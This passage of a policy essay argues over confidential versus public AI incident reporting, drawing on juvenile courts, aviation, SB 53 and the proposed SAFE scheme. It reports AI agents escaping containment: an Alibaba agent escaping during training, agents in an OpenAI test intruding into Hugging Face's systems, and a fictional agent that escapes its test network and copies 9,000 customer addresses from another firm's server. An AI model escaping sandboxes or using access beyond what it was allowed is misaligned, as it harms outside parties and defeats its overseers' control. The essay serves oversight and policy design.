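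Juvenile courts heard about children from whoever filed a petition, and some AI incidents come to light in a similar way. Hugging Face found the intruder in its own systems. In a comment on Gabriel Accascina's CircleID article, Justin Flores describes a case at the Chinese company Alibaba in which a cloud firewall caught an agent called ROME that had escaped during training. The team assumed this was an ordinary security breach until it matched the firewall's timestamps to its training records. People also notice failures that software misses. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) cites research on generative AI cloud services in which people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3 percent of incidents.

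The AI incidents most like juvenile court cases are those that an outsider already knows about. The argument for confidentiality is weakest for these incidents, because promising secrecy achieves little once an outsider knows.

Children whom the juvenile court spared proportional punishment remained under state supervision, and a probation officer could visit them for years. A company that receives confidentiality and a penalty waiver may get no supervision. A system that copied the juvenile court closely would send an examiner into the company after each report, however minor the incident, with the power to stop a type of test until satisfied. Companies that favor the precedent for its secrecy might object to this supervision. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes a milder arrangement, in which companies that discover a violation through systematic auditing, disclose it promptly and correct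 it could receive reduced penalties or immunity, except in certain serious or bad-faith cases. The duty to correct the violation would serve as the disposition, the juvenile court's equivalent of a sentence, provided that someone checked the correction.

Juvenile courts and American aviation both limited confidentiality in the most serious cases. Juvenile judges could send the worst cases to criminal court, and American aviation publishes its crash investigations while keeping pilots' accounts of near misses confidential. California's SB 53 nearly reverses this pattern, since it keeps reports of the worst incidents confidential and requires almost no reporting of near misses. A developer whose model kills someone can therefore expect more secrecy from the state than an airline can after a crash, even though the Legislature, in the act's findings reproduced by AGORA, credits greater transparency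 with advancing "accountability, competition, and public trust".

Illinois eventually destroys most juvenile records, partly because an old offence becomes less informative about the adult over time. An AI incident record can become more informative, because later failures may show that the first was not a one-off. The case for confidentiality is strongest in the early weeks, when attackers could exploit an unrepaired flaw. AI incident reports should therefore start confidential and become public later, but SB 53 sets no date for releasing them.

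Victims also fare worse under the AI law. Illinois at least tells them who the child is and what the court ordered, but if an AI agent enters a business's servers, SB 53 gives the business no right to learn even that a report exists.

A defender of the comparison could still argue that stigma falls on the wrong companies. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) point out that while reporting remains largely voluntary, companies that offer information will face more scrutiny than those that don't. In July 2026 KQED noted that only OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly disclosed containment failures, and that other developers' silence did not prove they had had none. A customer who avoided those two companies because of their disclosures would be rewarding silence. The Chicago study of first arrests similarly found that young people's later arrests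 reflected official attention more than their own conduct. This similarity supports treating a company that reports an incident more gently than one that hides it. But a state could also solve the problem by requiring every developer to report publicly, so that disclosure no longer singled anyone out.

The opposing argument is that juvenile secrecy, despite its failures, protected a child whose interests could outweigh the public's, while a confidential AI incident report protects only the institution's wish for privacy. In Luzerne County, the closest parallel to a sealed AI report is the detention company's lawsuit to stop auditors from releasing its "trade secrets". This objection is strong when an incident has harmed someone outside the company, but weaker for a near miss that only the company knows about, because the public learns nothing from an openness rule if the company keeps quiet.

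### The AI system as the child

The comparison changes if the AI system is the child and its developer is the parent. The developer trains the model, decides when to release it and can restrain it. If the developer fails, the state steps in, as it does under *parens patriae*. The disposition might be retraining, close monitoring or removal from service.

The comparison gives developers much less protection if the models are treated as the children and the developers as the parents. Juvenile court secrecy was for the child's benefit, while the parents were often the people whose conduct the court had to judge. Under the 1899 act, a judge could take a child away from neglectful or cruel parents. OpenAI turned off its models' safeguards and put the models in a sandbox with an undiscovered flaw, so the case would look more like a neglect petition than a delinquency case. The court would want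 to know what OpenAI had done, but OpenAI's outside investigators agreed not to examine much of that.

Keeping incident reports confidential also does little for the model itself. A juvenile record hurts a person who later applies for a job or a flat, whereas a model's bad reputation hurts the company that sells access to it.

A fresh start is also harder to justify for a model than for a child, because a fault in a model's weights is present in every copy, while one child's theft is not evidence about other children. During OpenAI's test, hundreds of agents built on a few models joined the same attack.

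Shared faults can also be hard to see from any one place. If the clinic's calendar agent wrongly empties a calendar once in every 100,000 working days, a clinic that opens 250 days a year would expect this once in 400 years, and would reasonably call it a freak accident. If 40,000 clinics use the agent, it happens about 100 times a year. Sealing each clinic's report would hide the pattern from everyone except the official who received them all, and that official might not connect them. Sidhu and colleagues list how to count such cases as an open problem, because a failure that recurs across many deployments could be one incident or many. A report that gave the number of deployments at risk would help with either way of counting.

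*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) notes that a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to ignore its restrictions, often works on several developers' models. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026), in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, complain that people report such flaws to only one company. They built FLARE-AI, a system meant to send one report to everyone who needs it. When they released it in July, only a few organisations had agreed to receive its reports.

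A fresh start might make sense for a new version of a model, once the developer has retrained it and outside testers have failed to reproduce the fault. Even then the record should remain, because the next model may share much of the same training data, and people may still use uncorrected copies of the old model if the developer released its weights for download. Illinois can destroy a child's file with less risk because the file mainly concerns one person.

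### The published arguments

The Federation of American Scientists, a policy organisation, published a plan by Croxton and colleagues for a voluntary national reporting hub. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, later published *Establishing an AI Incident Reporting Database*, a memo by Robusto, who had co-written the plan. The two organisations therefore offer largely the same argument, and their agreement is not independent support for it.

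The argument starts with the incidents that companies know about but public databases lack. To collect these, the hub would require very little information on its form but invite as much detail as possible. Robusto wants Congress to guarantee confidentiality by statute, which is usually harder to change than an agency's promise.

Croxton and colleagues also suggest that contributing companies could see the hub's data earlier, or in more detail, than other people. A contributor that refused to share even a redacted version of its own report with the others would lose this privilege. The whole hub would cost an estimated $10–25 million a year, and the privilege would give companies a reason to report without waiving any penalties. But a clinic that uses an AI agent and has never filed a report would learn less about the agent's failures than the companies that caused them.

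Bommasani and colleagues, whose report first set out the "trust but verify" approach behind SB 53, take a middle position that would let reports stay confidential within government and let agencies share anonymised findings with other developers. Elsewhere in the report, they argue that transparency policy should often put the public first, because citizens, journalists and academics are often the first to identify a technology's harms. They also warn that people often fail to report even when the law requires it, as with adverse reactions to vaccines. They think reporting works better when reporters share an interest in the result or have some legal protection.

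Accascina accepts confidentiality too, but his default is "reports confidential, lessons public". Exceptions should be narrow, documented, open to review and limited in time. The company could correct errors and point out dangers, but it could not be the only judge of whether publication was safe. Otherwise, he worries, "public safety" will come to include a company's reputation. He also points out that people build AI wherever they can get weights and computing power, so if lessons stay within a membership scheme such as the industry's draft SAFE, everyone else will repeat mistakes that the members already understand.

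Arnold and Llerena accept confidentiality for trade secrets but make the strongest case for public discussion of serious events. After the Hugging Face intrusion, outside experts asked how hard it had been to escape the sandbox, whether the test had pushed the models towards cheating, and whether OpenAI had seen warnings. Employees of OpenAI and its competitors asked some of the questions. If the only account had been in a sealed file, a few officials would have had to think of those questions themselves.

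Researchers who use public incident databases have a related interest in disclosure. According to Sidhu and colleagues, researchers have used the databases to find recurring harms, compare developers' assumptions about risk with what happened, and study who takes responsibility afterwards. The databases also pressure companies to monitor their systems properly.

The same databases show how much the press misses. The AI Incident Database held 1,200 incidents in October 2025, according to Abraham, Chen and colleagues in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026). In more than ten years, only 75 of the incidents they analysed involved self-driving vehicles, and the average reporting delay was 170 days. As with pilots' reports, a rise in entries need not mean that the danger has grown. Abraham and colleagues had better data for self-driving cars because California requires companies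 that test them on public roads to report collisions. The state also has figures for the miles driven, so researchers can calculate a crash rate.

Supporters of confidentiality are right that news stories are a poor substitute for companies' own records. But the better data on cars came from a legal duty to report, not a promise of secrecy, though such a duty is harder to enforce where there are no witnesses. Americans for Responsible Innovation has itself raised this problem in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), which complains that the act has no systematic way to verify compliance and so leaves enforcement to the press, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. A voluntary hub would be even less able to discover what a company had left out. When Flores asked what SAFE could offer without air traffic control's view of events, Accascina replied that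 it would at least be "a common system of record". Such a record would be useful, but it would not ensure that companies reported truthfully.

Openness is harder to defend for technical detail. OpenAI chose to publish its account of the intrusion, and it might have written less if it had expected to answer every question in public. A precise description of a flaw can also help attackers. Bommasani and colleagues sensibly suggest telling the public about the general risk, but disclosing a specific vulnerability first to the people who can repair it.

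Hugging Face, the victim, seems to accept some secrecy. Less than three weeks after Hugging Face announced the intrusion, the Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) listed it among the companies whose staff had drafted the SAFE scheme. The scheme combines confidential reports with timely notice to the organisations affected.

The case for secrecy is therefore strongest for near misses inside a company and for details that attackers could use, and weak for hiding the fact that a particular company's system harmed an outsider.

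### Rules that answer the earlier failures

A reporting law could follow that division. A company could confidentially report a near miss that stayed inside the company. If an incident reached someone else's systems, the company's name would become public after a short delay, though some technical details could stay sealed for longer. A death or serious injury would lead to a public investigation, as a plane crash does. Six further choices would address failures that have already occurred in courts, aviation, medicine or AI companies, though each choice has drawbacks.

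Confidential reports should go to a body that neither punishes the companies nor depends on them. Pilots would not report to the FAA but did report to NASA. Accascina objects that SAFE has no equivalent of NASA, since participating organisations would run it and governments would be "non-controlling observers". CSET also recommends an independent agency to investigate the causes of significant incidents. Such bodies need money and experts, who are few. The Carnegie Endowment report by Ziosi and colleagues lists 18 writers and advisers, of whom one now works at the California office that receives incident reports, one at Anthropic and one at OpenAI. A strict ban on moves between these bodies and the companies would make recruitment harder still. An independent body also could not order a company to stop a dangerous test. It would have to pass urgent cases to a regulator, and some companies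 would therefore report less.

Either serious harm or concealment should end the protection. Otherwise a company could falsify its logs, file a vague report and still be protected. But this would give companies with the most to hide the least reason to come forward, so the law would also need inspections and penalties to make hiding riskier, as in the earlier decision rule.

The boundary would also cause problems. Arnold and Llerena criticise existing laws for making a company decide whether a model was deceptive, or increased catastrophic risk, before anyone has investigated. The law could instead require a brief notice of every incident and let the recipient classify it later, but the company would then have to file without knowing how much protection it would receive.

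People affected by an incident should hear about it within days. Gerald Gault's mother had to find out for herself that the sheriff had taken her son, and the Philadelphia police waited two months to learn that a tip about a murder was false. But notice will often end the secrecy in practice, because victims can talk to reporters and American courts seldom let a state stop the press from publishing what it has lawfully learned. Early notices will also sometimes be wrong, and people will ignore them if companies send too many.

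The seal on technical details should expire, perhaps after six months, unless someone outside the company extends it and publishes the reason. Pennsylvania's auditors began their dispute with the detention company in 2004, but the public did not see the final audit until 2008. An expiry date would stop a temporary seal from becoming permanent through neglect. It would also weaken the promise of confidentiality to companies, because an executive who expects a damaging story in six months may choose not to report the incident.

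A confidential report should not protect facts that someone can find in another way. American hospitals tried to stretch their privilege to cover records that state law already required, and AI companies would be tempted to do the same. A lawyer should be able to obtain the agent's original logs even if a court cannot use the company's analysis of them. This works only if the logs survive, and Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) reports that SAFE would require participants to preserve detailed records of what went wrong. The victim would still lose the use of the company's candid analysis, which may explain the failure better than thousands of lines of logs. The company would also lose something, because opposing lawyers who heard about a report would know where to look.

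Someone also has to oversee the recipient, or it can ignore a report unnoticed, as Pennsylvania's Judicial Conduct Board did. An outside auditor should be able to read every AI incident report, and the recipient should publish a numbered list with the date of each report and of each action taken. However, the auditor could also leak reports, and if the recipient gets only a few a year, the published dates could reveal which company sent them.

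That last problem affects any attempt to de-identify reports from frontier developers. NASA can hide one pilot among the thousands who write to it each month, but KQED mentions a safety index that covers just nine leading AI companies. *Beyond Predictable Paths* recommends that standardised reports avoid narrative and use categories broad enough to each contain a sufficient number of reports. If the nine companies sent 12 reports in a year and every category had to contain at least five, there could be at most two categories. Categories as broad as "agents" and "everything else" might protect the companies, but nobody would learn from them how to prevent the next incident.

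More detail would soon identify the company. Few developers run large hacking tests, and their employees often know people at rival companies. Sidhu and colleagues also cite research in which attackers recovered sensitive information from pseudonymised or aggregated data. De-identification is more promising for the thousands of clinics and other businesses that use AI agents. A frontier developer would be better off with a promise to withhold its name for a fixed time than with a promise of anonymity, because its rivals could identify it anyway.

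### One intrusion under three rules

Harrow, a fictional AI developer, is testing how well an agent can find flaws in software. The agent escapes from the test network through a tool that downloads software packages. It then logs in to a server at Tidewater Freight with a password an employee left in public code. It copies 9,000 customer addresses because it mistakes the file for part of the test. That evening (day 0), Harrow's staff see the connection in their logs and shut the agent down. Two rival developers use the same tool in their own tests.

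SB 53 would probably not require a report because nobody was hurt, so the example uses three broader laws. Under the sealed law, Harrow has 15 days to send a short report through a confidential page like the one on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* website. The public law has the same deadline, but the regulator posts the report as soon as it arrives.

The tiered law's deadlines come from SAFE. According to Channel Dive, SAFE's members would have 72 hours to notify customers of a credible data exposure, four business days to report an incident to the exchange, and 30 days to publish a preliminary account. The tiered law makes these deadlines compulsory and extends the customer notice to anyone affected. An independent body receives the reports and passes this one to the regulator because the agent reached another company's server.

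Assuming that Harrow obeys the law, this is what each party knows after 30 days:

| Party | Sealed reporting | Public reporting | Tiered reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Both companies' names, the date and a short statement, but perhaps not which tool failed | The same report, plus anything that journalists and researchers have worked out since day 15 | The full account, including the tool, the copied addresses and the design of the test |
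| Tidewater | Whatever its own logs show, which may be one login with a valid password | That Harrow was responsible, if someone at Tidewater has seen the website or heard from a reporter | Since day 3, that Harrow's agent copied the addresses, and which password it used |
| Rival developers | Nothing, so they keep using the tool | That an agent escaped at Harrow, and which tool failed if the report mentions it | Since the second week, that the tool is unsafe, and since day 30, that the warning came from Harrow's incident |
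| The public | Nothing, unless someone talks | Since day 15, the names of both companies and a short account | Since day 30, both names, the general cause and what Harrow has changed, but not the technical details |

The sealed law harms Tidewater most. Its managers may never notice the login, or they may spend weeks looking for a criminal or suspecting an employee. Its customers don't know that someone else has their addresses.

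Public reporting is better for almost everyone outside Harrow, but it creates a risk for other users of the package tool. If Harrow's report names the tool on day 15, attackers can read about the flaw as soon as the people who need to fix it. If the report omits the tool, the rival developers learn that something went wrong but not what to change. The tiered law handles this better because the independent body can warn the tool's maker and its main users before the public account appears.

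Harrow might not file a report under any of these laws. Its own logs contain the best evidence, while Tidewater's contain only a login that looks normal. The public and tiered laws would both put Harrow's name in the news within a month, which gives it a reason to hide the intrusion. The tiered law can't remove that reason without also hiding Harrow's responsibility from its victim, so it has to rely on penalties for concealment, inspections and the chance that an engineer will speak up.

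Confidentiality would be more useful if a firewall had stopped the agent just after it left the test network. Tidewater would have lost nothing, and only Harrow would have known. Under the public law, Harrow would then have to disclose an embarrassing event that no outsider could have discovered. Under the tiered law, Harrow could report the near miss without a penalty or a public announcement, and the independent body could warn the two rivals about the tool. The rivals might guess where the warning came from, but they would have time to change their own tests. If the independent body had sent no warning by day 30, its auditor would find a report with no action recorded beside it and could ask why.
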